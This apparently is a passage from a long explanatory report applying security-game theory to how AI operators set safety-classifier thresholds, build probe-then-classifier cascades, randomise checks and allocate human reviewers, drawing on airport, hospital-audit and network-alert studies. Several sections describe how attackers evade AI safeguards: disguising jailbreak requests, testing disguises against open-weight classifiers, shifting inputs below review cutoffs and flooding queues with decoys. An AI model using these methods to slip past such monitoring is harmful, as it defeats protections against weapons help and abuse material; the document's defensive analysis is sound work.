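Equalisation is less complete than in the patrol game. The defender has no fixed budget to use up, so each user's threshold also depends on the losses from blocked legitimate email and ordinary phishing. A very valuable user can stay above Λ if a stricter filter would block too much legitimate email, and a user who receives a lot of ordinary phishing can stay below Λ.

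Laszka and colleagues tested the method on 31 invented users, with simple classifiers trained on two public email collections. They compared it with two policies that gave every user the same threshold. One assumed random targets, and the other assumed the attacker would target the users who could cause the most damage. The strategic thresholds led to lower losses in every case, and the advantage did not shrink as the attacker targeted more people. But since neither alternative varied the threshold by user, some of the gain may come from personalising the filter rather than from anticipating the attacker.

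Zhao, An and Kiekintveld (2016) extended the game in *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* by letting the attacker make a sequence of attacks. Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016) extended it in *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* to independent defenders who each choose their own thresholds, and found that the equilibrium of the simultaneous game is also the best outcome for the group.

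### Two channels with one limit on wrongful blocks

For an AI operator, the users in this game become channels. Suppose text is worth 10 to the attacker and images 8, and the operator handles 900,000 harmless text conversations and 100,000 harmless image conversations a day. It will accept 1,000 wrongful blocks a day in total. Suppose also that each classifier has a curve of the form

false-positive rate = a × (1/f − 1)

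where f is again the miss rate, and a is the false-positive rate at which the classifier catches half of all attacks. The text classifier is better, with a = 0.01%, and the image classifier has a = 0.05%. (All of these figures are invented.)

The attacker's return on a channel is V × f. If both returns equal w, then f = w/V, and a channel with n harmless conversations produces n × a × (V/w − 1) wrongful blocks. Setting the total equal to 1,000 gives

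w = Σ(n × a × V) / (1,000 + Σ(n × a)) = 1,300/1,140 = 1.14

| Rule for setting thresholds | Detection: text / image | Wrongful blocks: text / image | Return: text / image | Attacker's best, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same false-positive rate | 90.9% / 66.7% | 900 / 100 | 0.91 / 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Same detection rate | 87.7% / 87.7% | 643 / 357 | 1.23 / 0.98 | 1.23 |
| Same return to attacker | 88.6% / 85.7% | 699 / 301 | 1.14 / 1.14 | 1.14 |

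The best thresholds wrongly block a larger share of harmless image conversations (0.30%) than of harmless text conversations (0.08%), because the image classifier is weaker. Using the same false-positive rate on both channels seems fairer to users, but it more than doubles what the attacker can get, because the image classifier misses a third of attacks at that rate.

Harmless traffic matters as much as the classifiers do. If image traffic grows to 500,000 conversations a day and the limit rises in proportion, to 1,400 wrongful blocks, w goes up to 1.67. The text classifier and text traffic are unchanged, but detection on text falls from 89% to 83% because the operator has to loosen the text threshold to leave room for more wrongful blocks on images.

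If better training examples halved a for images in the original case, w would fall to 0.99. To reach the same w by tightening thresholds alone, the operator would need to accept 18% more wrongful blocks.

Laszka and colleagues penalize each false positive instead of limiting the number. At a limit of 1,000 wrongful blocks, allowing one more lowers w by about 0.001. That limit is therefore about right for an operator that expects one serious attack a day and thinks a wrongful block does a thousandth as much harm as one unit of V.

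### Randomising the threshold

So far, the attacker has chosen only the target. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) lets the attacker choose how strong an attack to send. The paper's example is someone guessing passwords on a server. Faster guessing is more likely to succeed but also more likely to set off the detector. If the threshold is fixed and the attacker knows it, the best plan is to guess at a rate just below it.

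Suppose a lax threshold lets through attacks of strength up to 10 and a strict one lets through attacks of strength up to 4. The attacker gains an attack's strength if it goes undetected and loses 2 if it is detected. If the defender uses the strict threshold with probability q, the attacker gains 10(1 − q) − 2q on average from an attack of strength 10, and always gains 4 from an attack of strength 4. The attacker therefore prefers the weaker attack once q passes one half. By setting q just above one half, the defender faces only weak attacks and incurs the strict threshold's false positives only about half the time.

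Lisý and colleagues applied the idea to ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector. When the defender committed to a random policy in advance, its expected loss was 5–20% lower than with the best single threshold, and 15% lower on average. When both sides chose at once, the average reduction was 9%. In the patrol games, by contrast, the defender's coverage is the same whether it announces its policy or keeps it secret. Randomizing between only two thresholds achieved much of the reduction in loss.

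The size of the saving depends on false-positive rates that are too high for any chat product. In the password example, the defender spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold that flags nearly 80% of harmless activity. Anthropic's early classifiers were hard to deploy at a refusal rate of 0.38%. A user who can resend a request will also eventually get the lax threshold, so an operator would have to keep each account on the same randomly drawn threshold for some period.

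The mechanism may still carry over, because disguising a request often weakens the answer. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. So if a threshold forces attackers to disguise their requests more heavily, they gain less even when they get past the classifier.

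The classifier itself can be deterministic. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) separates learning what attackers prefer from deciding which cases to act on, and randomizes those decisions within operational limits.

### What a cascade costs

A cascade has at least two thresholds, and the first can be much looser than the last because crossing it only triggers another check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage cascade protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, which works roughly as follows for every million exchanges (a user's messages together with the model's replies).

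1. A linear probe scores all one million while the model is writing. The probe is a very small classifier that reads activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no cost.

2. The probe escalates about 55,000 exchanges, or 5.5%.

3. A second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores those 55,000. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

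4. If the combined score passes the final threshold, the system refuses. This happens in about 500 exchanges, or 0.05%.

The compute needed per exchange is the first stage's compute plus the escalated share times the second stage's. In an earlier cascade, the first stage was a separate model that used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total. Replacing that first stage with a probe leaves only the compute for the 5.5% of traffic that is escalated, which is consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

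The comparison covers four systems. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts (number found) | Production traffic refused |
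|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 (13) | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 (2) | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1) | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and well documented, but not all of it came from the cascade. Moving to a newer second-stage model cut costs threefold by itself. The robustness ranking is less certain. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the last system and found one serious jailbreak. At the first system's rate they would have found between three and four, so luck could explain much of the difference. Specialists outside the bounty programme also used considerable effort and automated tools to find jailbreaks against the third system that worked across the questions.

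Coverage matters again in a cascade. An operator that inspected 5.5% of exchanges at random would have a coverage of 0.055. If a probe escalated the same amount of traffic but caught 95% of attacks, coverage would be 0.95 with the same second-stage computing. If the second classifier then caught 90% of those attacks, the cascade would stop 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of all attacks. The two-channel calculation applies here too, but escalated harmless exchanges replace wrongful blocks, and the second stage's computing capacity sets the limit.

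Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide more cases itself. It clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and such a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost. The error bars were wide and overlapped at most settings, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

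A cheap first stage can also miss most attacks in one stream of traffic. A standard probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in prompts that ran to hundreds of thousands of words. An operator that had tested only short prompts would not have known about this gap. Training on long prompts fixed it but raised training costs 22-fold. Other probe designs closed most of the gap without long training examples. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

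### Fable 5's biology block

Anthropic made an unusually public threshold decision when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company expected many false positives and knew they would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

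In Laszka and colleagues' terms, L was potentially catastrophic, so a very low miss rate justified losing a lot of legitimate use. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, in this case Opus 5, so someone asking about a blood test still got an answer. This reduced C, the harm from each wrongful block, and a lower C justifies a stricter threshold.

When Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable handed to Opus fell by about 85%. If both versions ran on the same requests, Anthropic now allows at least 85 of every 100 that the original classifier diverted. Fable still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot yet use it for much of their research.

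There is a published figure for the benefit of this change, but not for the risk. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate from before or after the change. The original classifier also blocked a wide margin of requests that were very probably harmless, so a disguised request had to look quite unlike biology to get through. With a narrower margin, an attacker may need less disguise, unless the retrained classifier is good enough at telling harmful requests from harmless ones to compensate.

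### Images and audio

A block like this protects the model only if it works on every channel. An operator that adds a modality can train a classifier to read the new inputs directly, or convert them to text and use its existing text classifier.

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, classifies images directly. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a model with 3 billion parameters that runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card and accepts text, an image or both. The operator writes a policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and gets back a score between 0 and 1. The operator can therefore use one model on two channels, with a different question and threshold for each.

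Its average F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, is 84.9% on text and 83.8% on tests that include images. These similar scores are weak evidence that the classifier protects images as well as text. The benchmarks differ, only three include images, and F1 on a test set full of violations doesn't give the false-positive rate on real traffic, where violations are rare.

Calvi and colleagues say image data is hard to get because public collections are fewer, smaller and narrower than those for text, and a language model cannot simply generate new unsafe images. To compensate, they used ordinary photographs as harmless examples and about 2,000 ways of wording the questions. They labelled an image and its accompanying text as unsafe if either part was unsafe, so a picture and caption that are harmful only in combination would count as safe.

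Shieldstral does not take audio. Its weights are open, so attackers can run a copy too and test disguises against it before sending anything. Lisý and colleagues recommend a randomised threshold in this situation.

Transcribing speech avoids most of the shortage of training data. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) transcribe recordings with the speech recogniser Whisper and pass the words to a text classifier, which judged the content correctly in 94% of their speech tests. They also prepared the classifier for transcription errors by converting training text to speech and back. Even when trained only on English, it improved on its base model in all 17 languages tested. A transcript of the person asking how to make a toxic agent would contain nearly everything that matters.

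A transcript omits the speaker's voice and all non-speech sounds, so it cannot show that a speaker in a sexual recording sounds like a child, that a voice imitates a public figure, or that there is gunfire in the background. Kang and colleagues therefore run a second classifier on the audio and use rules to combine its results with those of the transcript classifier. For example, a rule might block a recording only if the child-voice and sexual-content scores both exceed their thresholds.

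The combined system was right in 87% of cases on average across their tests, compared with 74% for Gemini 3 acting as a judge of the audio. It took 1.4 seconds per recording, against 3.2 for Gemini, although the researchers ran their system locally and reached Gemini over the internet. Their benchmark also favours their design, because they kept only unsafe recordings that ordinary moderation of the transcript had failed to flag. The results therefore show that moderating transcripts misses some harms, but not how often it would miss them in normal use.

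Developers' published image results are hard to convert into a detection rate. OpenAI's image tests of Astra score whether the model's reply to a prohibited request is safe, and Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure how well the model itself handles the request, but an operator setting a threshold needs to know how often a separate monitor would catch it and how many harmless images that monitor would flag. OpenAI's image classifier for child sexual abuse material covers only that content. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates for production traffic as a whole, and even with an overall rate of 0.05%, the rate on images could be much higher or lower.

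## Sharing human reviewers between channels

Before an operator closes an account or reports someone to the police, it usually wants a person to confirm what the classifier flagged. Each flag therefore joins a queue, and harmless inputs make up nearly all of that queue. Suppose an operator receives 10 million images a day and one in 100,000 is abusive, which makes 100 abusive images. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

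true flags = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

precision = 90 / 10,090 = 0.9%

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. It is below 1% here because the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks, is low. If a reviewer can check 500 images a day, the operator needs about 20 reviewers for this queue. Each reviewer then sees four or five abusive images a day among nearly 500 harmless ones.

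A perfect detection rate would add only ten flags a day to the queue, while halving the false-positive rate would free ten reviewers. If traffic doubles, the operator can buy more computing power for the classifier but must also find and train 20 more reviewers. Reviewers also miss things. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) warns that noise, sunlight and other distractions can make security staff miss perhaps 15% of the alarms on their own screening devices, and advises venues to measure the real rate. If image reviewers missed the same share, they would confirm about 76 of the 90.

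### OpenAI's image classifier

A better classifier can shorten the queue. OpenAI announced a new image classifier for child sexual abuse material, free to vetted organisations, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive. In the example above, the same improvement would cut the queue from 10,090 images to about 5,250 and the reviewers needed from 20 to between ten and eleven. Even then, only 1.7% of flagged images would be abusive.

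Three companies tested the classifier early, and each measured something different. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision only for the highest-scoring flags. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for banning as well as the classifier's precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. Another operator can't predict the length of its review queue from any of these figures.

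Precision is especially hard to carry over from one setting to another. At the example's detection and false-positive rates, precision would be 99.9% on a test set in which half the images were abusive, but 0.9% on the operator's traffic. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI's documentation explains this difference, which an organisation has to understand to plan its review capacity. ROOST, which makes free review software, also says that an organisation must have a way to review and report flagged content before OpenAI will approve it. The organisation therefore has to pay for reviewers even though the classifier is free.

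The detection rate also differs between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the miss rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the consequences depend on whether the test images resemble real ones. Other developers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their classifiers do better.

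Reviewers never see an image that the classifier misses, so adding reviewers would not close this gap. The operator would have to improve the classifier or accept more false flags. ROOST also reports weaker results for the youngest children.

### What an hour of review covers

Reviewers who can work on any channel still work through some channels much faster than others. They can skim a text conversation, search it for a word and stop once its purpose is clear. Ten minutes of audio takes about ten minutes to check unless a transcript is enough. Video takes as long as audio, but reviewers have to watch as well as listen, and the harmful part may last only a few seconds.

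Video can also produce more false flags per item. OpenAI has not yet tested its classifier on video. An image classifier run on one frame per second of a ten-minute clip would make 600 decisions. If errors on different frames were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame would give a harmless clip a 45% chance of at least one false flag. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it could easily be far above 0.1%.

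The amount of protection an hour buys depends on the length of the queue as well as the time per item. Suppose an operator has 25 reviewers and these three queues (again with invented figures):

| Queue | Flags per day | Checks per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed to clear it | Coverage from one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3,000 | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Images | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 5% |
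| Audio | 400 | 40 | 10 | 10% |

Text, images and audio are again worth 10, 8 and 4 to the attacker. For simplicity, this example assumes that the classifiers flag every attack and reviewers recognise every attack they see. The best split puts 16.4 reviewers on text and 8.6 on images, which lowers the attacker's value w to 4.55. Audio gets no reviewers, even though each one would cover a larger share of the queue there than on the other channels, because an unreviewed attack on audio is worth only 4, which is less than w.

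A manager might instead assign staff in proportion to the number of flags. Images would then get 18.7 of the 25 reviewers and text only 5.6, and an attack on text would return 8.1. The text queue is much shorter than the image queue, but each item in it takes five times as long to review.

This calculation leaves out the strain of looking at abusive images. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the mental health risks to investigators who see a lot of this material, so an operator may have to limit each person's hours on that queue even when the game's solution assigns more.

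### Screening games and alarm games

The patrol models in earlier sections leave most targets unprotected at any given moment. In airport security, by contrast, every passenger goes through some screening, but more thorough screening is scarce. Brown and colleagues modelled this in 2016 in work for the US Transportation Security Administration. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes their threat screening game, in which the attacker poses as a passenger and chooses to arrive when detection is least likely, such as during a busy hour with many low-risk passengers.

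*Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) gives the formal version. Passengers fall into categories, and screening tools such as X-ray machines and metal detectors combine into teams. Each team has a probability below 1 of catching an attacker. The defender decides how many passengers of each category to send to each team, under two conditions:

for each category, passengers sent to all teams = passengers in that category

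for each tool, passengers sent to teams that use it ≤ capacity of that tool

Suppose two flights carry 500 passengers each and are worth 10 and 8 to an attacker. Everyone walks through a metal detector, which catches 60% of attackers. A body scanner raises that to 90% but can handle only 300 of the 1,000 passengers. Scanning 300 passengers from the first flight would leave the attacker a return of 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 on the second. The best plan is to scan a random 207 passengers from the first flight and 93 from the second, which makes the attacker's return 2.76 on either flight.

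An AI operator could use the same model by treating inputs as passengers, channels as categories, and combinations of classifier, reasoning model and reviewer as teams. A reviewer would then be a tool that several teams share, and this sharing makes the general problem hard to compute. *The Mysteries of Security Games* shows that assigning passengers to teams under these limits is a very general packing problem, which includes a well-known hard problem on networks as a special case. The problem would be easy to solve by computer with only three channels and a few teams.

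Timing is a bigger obstacle. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticises early threat screening games for assuming that the airport knows exactly how many passengers will arrive in each hour and screens them all within that hour. Passengers actually arrive in bursts before flights, and later versions let some wait until the next period. Reviewers who work after the conversation can let a queue build up overnight, but a system that holds back an answer until someone has checked it has the same problem as the airport, with less room for delay.

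Schlenker and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to cybersecurity, with alerts in place of passengers and human analysts in place of screening teams. Blocki and colleagues (2013) had already adapted security games to auditing. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) object that these audit games still treat the problem as a set of targets to guard, like buildings. They also point out that in the earlier game for assigning alerts to analysts, there is only one attacker and both sides know in advance how many alerts of each type will arrive. Real counts vary a lot from day to day, and an auditor has to decide what to check after seeing them.

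In other models, guards respond to alarms. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016), in *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems*, study guards on a network of places where an alarm shows that an attack has begun somewhere in an area but not exactly where. Ignoring alarms can leave the defender arbitrarily worse off. If the alarm never misses an attack and never sounds falsely, guards should wait in place for a signal and then respond. The same group found in earlier work that when alarms miss many attacks, guards should also patrol when no alarm has sounded.

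The assumption of no false alarms is badly wrong for a queue in which 99% of flags are false. The advice to patrol without an alarm also works poorly here, because missed abusive images are so rare. In the image example, the classifier misses ten a day among nearly 10 million unflagged images. A reviewer who checked 500 of these at random each day would expect to find an abusive one about every 2,000 days. Random checks within the flagged queue would find far more.

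### Random order with a cap on each type

Yan and colleagues worked with Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where on a typical workday employees open electronic patient records about 1.8 million times and the system raises more than 30,000 alerts. An alert might mean that an employee has looked up a colleague, a neighbour or someone with the same surname. Most of these lookups are innocent, and the privacy officers can check only a small fraction of the alerts.

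The auditor's policy in their game has two parts. One is a random order over alert types, drawn from a list of possible orders with set probabilities. The other is a cap on the budget that each type may use. On a given day the auditor draws an order, checks alerts of the first type until they run out or reach the cap, and moves on to the next type until the whole budget is gone. If an attack raises an alert of type t, its chance of being audited is

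average over days of (alerts of type t checked / alerts of type t raised)

The attacker knows the policy but not which order the auditor will draw, and picks the record that gives the best expected payoff:

(1 − chance of audit) × benefit − chance of audit × penalty − cost of the attack

The game is zero-sum, so the auditor looks for the orders, probabilities and caps that make the attackers' best payoffs as low as possible. Even choosing the caps for a single fixed order is NP-hard, and seven alert types can come in 5,040 orders. Yan and colleagues therefore build up an approximate solution:

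1. Set generous caps and begin with one random order.

2. Find the best probabilities for the orders on the list, which is a linear program and quick to solve.

3. Construct a new order, one alert type at a time, that would improve the result, and add it to the list. Repeat until no such order turns up.

4. Lower the caps on one or more types, solve again, and keep the change if the auditor's loss falls.

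On a small artificial problem, this search came within about 1% of the true optimum after trying 2.5% of the possible caps. That problem has four alert types, with an average of 6, 5, 4 and 4 alerts a day. An undetected attack brings 3.4, 3.7, 4 or 4.3 depending on the type, detection costs the attacker 4, and every attempt costs 0.4. With a budget of six checks, the best cap is two checks for each type, so the auditor reaches three types a day and skips the fourth. The optimal policy uses four orders:

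| Order in which types are checked | Probability | Type skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 27% | 4 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 23% | 2 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 33% | 3 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 16% | 1 |

If every day brought exactly the average number of alerts, the attacker's expected payoffs on the four alert types would be 0.93, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.89. These are almost equal, as in the patrol game, but here the auditor equalizes them by shuffling a queue.

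If the auditor instead always starts with the most damaging type, it uses its whole budget checking all four alerts of type 4 and two of type 3. An attacker who raises an alert of type 2 is never caught and gains 3.7 − 0.4 = 3.3, about three and a half times as much as under the random policy.

Yan and colleagues found the same weakness in the hospital data. They took records from 28 workdays, sorted the alerts into seven types, and let any of 50 employees try to look up any of 50 patients. Checking the most damaging types first tended to do very poorly. Their policy led to lower losses than that method, random orders or random caps. With enough budget to check a little over a fifth of the average number of alerts, the auditor's loss fell to zero because no employee gained by attacking. A second test, on 1,000 credit card applications, gave a similar ranking.

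The zero deserves some caution because Yan and colleagues chose the payoffs themselves and say they did not test how sensitive the results are to them. Much of the effect also comes from the penalty. An employee who stands to gain 27 and to lose 15 if caught gives up once the chance of an audit passes 62%. Without the penalty, that chance would have to pass 96%. Many people who misuse a chatbot face a smaller penalty than a nurse who may lose a career for snooping, because they lose only an account that they can replace in minutes.

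### Attackers who watch the queue

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) gives the attacker more information. The game runs over many periods. Before each attack, the attacker knows the defender's randomized policy, how many alerts of each type are waiting, and which alerts the defender has already investigated. An attack succeeds if the defender investigates none of the alerts it raises.

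This game is too large to solve directly. Tong and colleagues start both sides with simple policies and solve the small game between them. They then train a neural network for each side to find the best response to the other's current mix of policies, add both responses to the game, and solve it again.

The researchers tested the method with Suricata, an open-source program that raises alerts about suspicious network traffic and ranks them by priority. In the simulation, harmless traffic raised about 92,000 alerts every half hour, and in the main tests the defender could investigate about 1,000 of them. The trained policy did 50% better than spreading investigations evenly over alert types, which in turn did significantly better than following Suricata's own priorities. An attacker who knows the ranking can choose an attack whose alerts rank near the bottom.

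Investigating about 1% of alerts can still be useful because some attacks raise several. One of the web attacks in the data raised six alerts of a type that harmless traffic also raised 1,600 times per period. If the defender used half its budget to investigate 500 random alerts of that type, those 500 would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the six.

The same researchers also tested the method on credit card fraud. The method's losses were typically at least 25% lower than with the alternatives, which included two earlier game-theoretic methods. Those two sometimes did worse than an even spread because they planned one period at a time while the attacker adapted between periods. One of them sets an order and a number of checks for each alert type, much like Yan and colleagues' method. An operator that recalculates its split daily without considering the previous day's backlog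 could have the same problem.

### What random sampling costs

When reviewers are scarce, checking the flags with the highest classifier scores works well as long as senders don't adapt. Suppose the image operator from the earlier example has eight reviewers, enough to check 4,000 of its 10,090 daily flags. If the 4,000 highest-scoring flags include 70 abusive images and the other 6,090 include 20, the reviewers find 70 of the 90. If the senders learn to alter their images so that they all score below the top 4,000, the reviewers find none.

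The operator can protect itself by setting aside some checks for a random sample of the low-scoring flags:

| Policy | High-scoring flags checked | Low-scoring flags checked | Found if senders do not adapt | Found if all 90 images score low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 100% | 0% | 70 | 0 |
| One check in ten on low scores | 90% | 7% | 64 | 6 |
| Equal return, if altering an image halves its value | 62% | 25% | 49 | 22 |
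| Same rate for every flag | 40% | 40% | 36 | 36 |

Setting aside one check in ten means missing about six more abusive images a day if the senders never adapt. The operator could avoid that loss by hiring one more reviewer. The third policy misses 21 more images a day, and it would take three more reviewers to keep that much sampling while checking every high-scoring flag. If an attacker can change an image's score freely, the ranking is useless and the operator does best to check every flag at the same rate. In most cases altering an input probably has some drawback for the attacker, as disguising requests did in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, and the best policy lies somewhere in between.

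Checking a small sample of low-scoring images also lets the operator see when attackers have switched to them. If one check in ten goes to low-scoring images, reviewers would normally find about nine abusive images a week among them. If every sender switched to low-scoring images, reviewers would find about 41. An operator that checked only high-scoring images would then find none and might conclude that the abuse had stopped.

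### Filling the queue with decoys

An attacker who knows roughly what the classifier reacts to can also overload reviewers by sending thousands of harmless images that trigger it. Because the images break no rule, a reviewer who opens one has no reason to ban the sender. If reviewers check the highest scores first, decoys that score higher than the real attack can keep them from reaching it.

Random selection prevents the attacker from ensuring that an item goes unreviewed, but decoys can still dilute coverage. In the example with 25 reviewers and three queues, 10,000 decoys a day would double the image queue. If the operator didn't reassign any reviewers, coverage on images would fall from 43% to 22% and an attack there would return 6.3. Moving three reviewers from text to images would equalize the returns on those two channels again, but at a w of 5.6 instead of 4.55, so decoys sent only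 through the image channel would raise the attacker's return on both.

Yan and colleagues assume that attackers won't manipulate the number of alerts, arguing that they would lose far more by doing so than they could gain from a few undetected violations. This is plausible for a hospital employee who would have to open thousands of records under their own name, but much less so for someone who can run a script over a free service. Their caps would still help, since a limit on image review keeps a flood of images from drawing every reviewer away from text. The operator can also sample accounts instead of individual flags. Ten thousand decoys from one account then count as a single entry in the draw, so the attacker needs thousands of accounts to get the same dilution.

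## Randomised inspection in the field: airports, flights, ports and wildlife parks

The hospital study and the network simulations did not involve the people who have to carry out a random schedule. Since 2007, police officers, air marshals, coast guards and park rangers have used or tested six scheduling systems that Milind Tambe and various colleagues built using security games.

| System | User | Targets | What it schedules |
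|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, from 2007 | Terminals and the roads leading to them | Vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service, from 2009 | International flights | Air marshals |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard, from 2011 in Boston | Port infrastructure and ferries | Boat patrols |
| GUARDS | US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), on trial | Airports | Security work other than passenger screening |
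| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, on trial | Metro fares | Ticket inspections |
| PAWS | Parks in Uganda and Cambodia | Wildlife, by square kilometre | Ranger patrols |

### Targets, payoffs and overrides

Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, describe two versions of ARMOR. One places vehicle checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport, and the other sends bomb-sniffing dogs to its eight terminals. In the checkpoint game, the police choose which roads to cover, and an attacker chooses a road or stays away. Airport security experts supplied formulas for the payoffs, which depend on passenger numbers, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attack would bring. ARMOR sets up a separate game for each time slot, using that day's conditions.

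The experts also described different types of attacker. In one illustration, the police think there is a 20% chance of facing a well-funded terrorist group and an 80% chance of facing an amateur. The group could do more damage, so its payoffs are larger. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch them.

Officers can force a checkpoint at a particular place and time, forbid one, or require at least one. ARMOR warns them if their restrictions have put a checkpoint where the optimal policy would rarely have one. The officers chose not to modify the schedules. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the schedules are good, but officers might also leave a random schedule alone because they find it hard to judge.

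IRIS has more constraints, because each air marshal must fly a tour that returns to the home city and allows time to board and leave each plane. The payoffs were also harder to collect. A test region had 2,571 flights in one week, so entering four payoffs for each would have taken 10,284 numbers. Users instead score attributes that many flights share, and IRIS calculates each flight's payoffs from those scores. The real attributes are confidential, but they could include the destination or the number of passengers. In the test, users entered only 114 values, and adding flights would not have increased that number. A scheduler can still edit the payoffs for one flight, draw another schedule from the same probabilities or reassign marshals by hand.

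*Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes how PROTECT plans Coast Guard patrols. Each schedule gives when a patrol starts, which infrastructure it visits and what the crew does at each place. The targets differ in value, and the model allows for attackers who do not always pick their best option. A later version for ferries was harder to design because the targets move.

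The TSA tested GUARDS at one undisclosed airport and intended to use it nationwide if the trial succeeded. The agency screens every passenger, but it also has hundreds of other security activities and too few officers to run them all at once. GUARDS had to choose among different kinds of activities to address many possible threats, and hundreds of staff at different airports had to be able to use it.

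TRUSTS had the simplest payoffs. Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro could board without passing a barrier, and fare evasion cost an estimated $5.6 million a year. In the game, riders observe how often inspectors appear and then decide whether to buy a ticket. The Sheriff's Department tries to maximise income from tickets and fines, so the payoffs can be set without estimating the value of an attack.

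PAWS gets most of its information from rangers' own records. The software divides a park into squares one kilometre across. A machine-learning model predicts the risk of poaching in each square from the terrain, the distance to roads and villages, the density of animals and the results of earlier patrols. A planner then works out routes that rangers can follow. Parks have very few rangers for their size. At one point, according to *AI for Social Impact*, 60 rangers patrolled almost 4,000 square kilometres at Murchison Falls in Uganda.

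### Simulations and expert opinion

Before ARMOR, the airport police rotated checkpoints around the inbound roads with some random changes, but they never used the same road two days running. An attacker who saw a checkpoint on one road could be sure that road would be clear the next day. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and looked for such patterns. Against this attacker, the police did worse with a strict rotation, or with a random schedule that ruled out repeats, than with ARMOR's policy.

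The researchers also used the airport's real payoffs to compare ARMOR with a policy that sent dogs to each terminal with equal probability. Averaged over four games, the police's expected payoff was 1.11 with three dog teams on ARMOR's schedules and −1.47 with six teams on uniform schedules. For one week of real flights with invented payoffs, a uniform policy achieved 81% of IRIS's payoff.

The game-theoretic policy was almost certain to do well in these comparisons, because the software maximises the defender's expected payoff against an attacker who responds optimally, and the simulations scored it on the same payoffs against the same kind of attacker. The simulations therefore can't show that the model is right, though they do help estimate the size of the policy's advantage if it is.

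Tests with people avoid part of this problem. Jain and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which ARMOR's scheduling methods generally performed very well against human opponents, although a method that exploited predictable habits in people's choices might have done better. For PROTECT, the Coast Guard compared the new schedules with schedules made by people and had a team of mock attackers analyse them. The public data showed that patrols had become less predictable, as the Coast Guard wanted, but an attacker might not notice or care about the difference.

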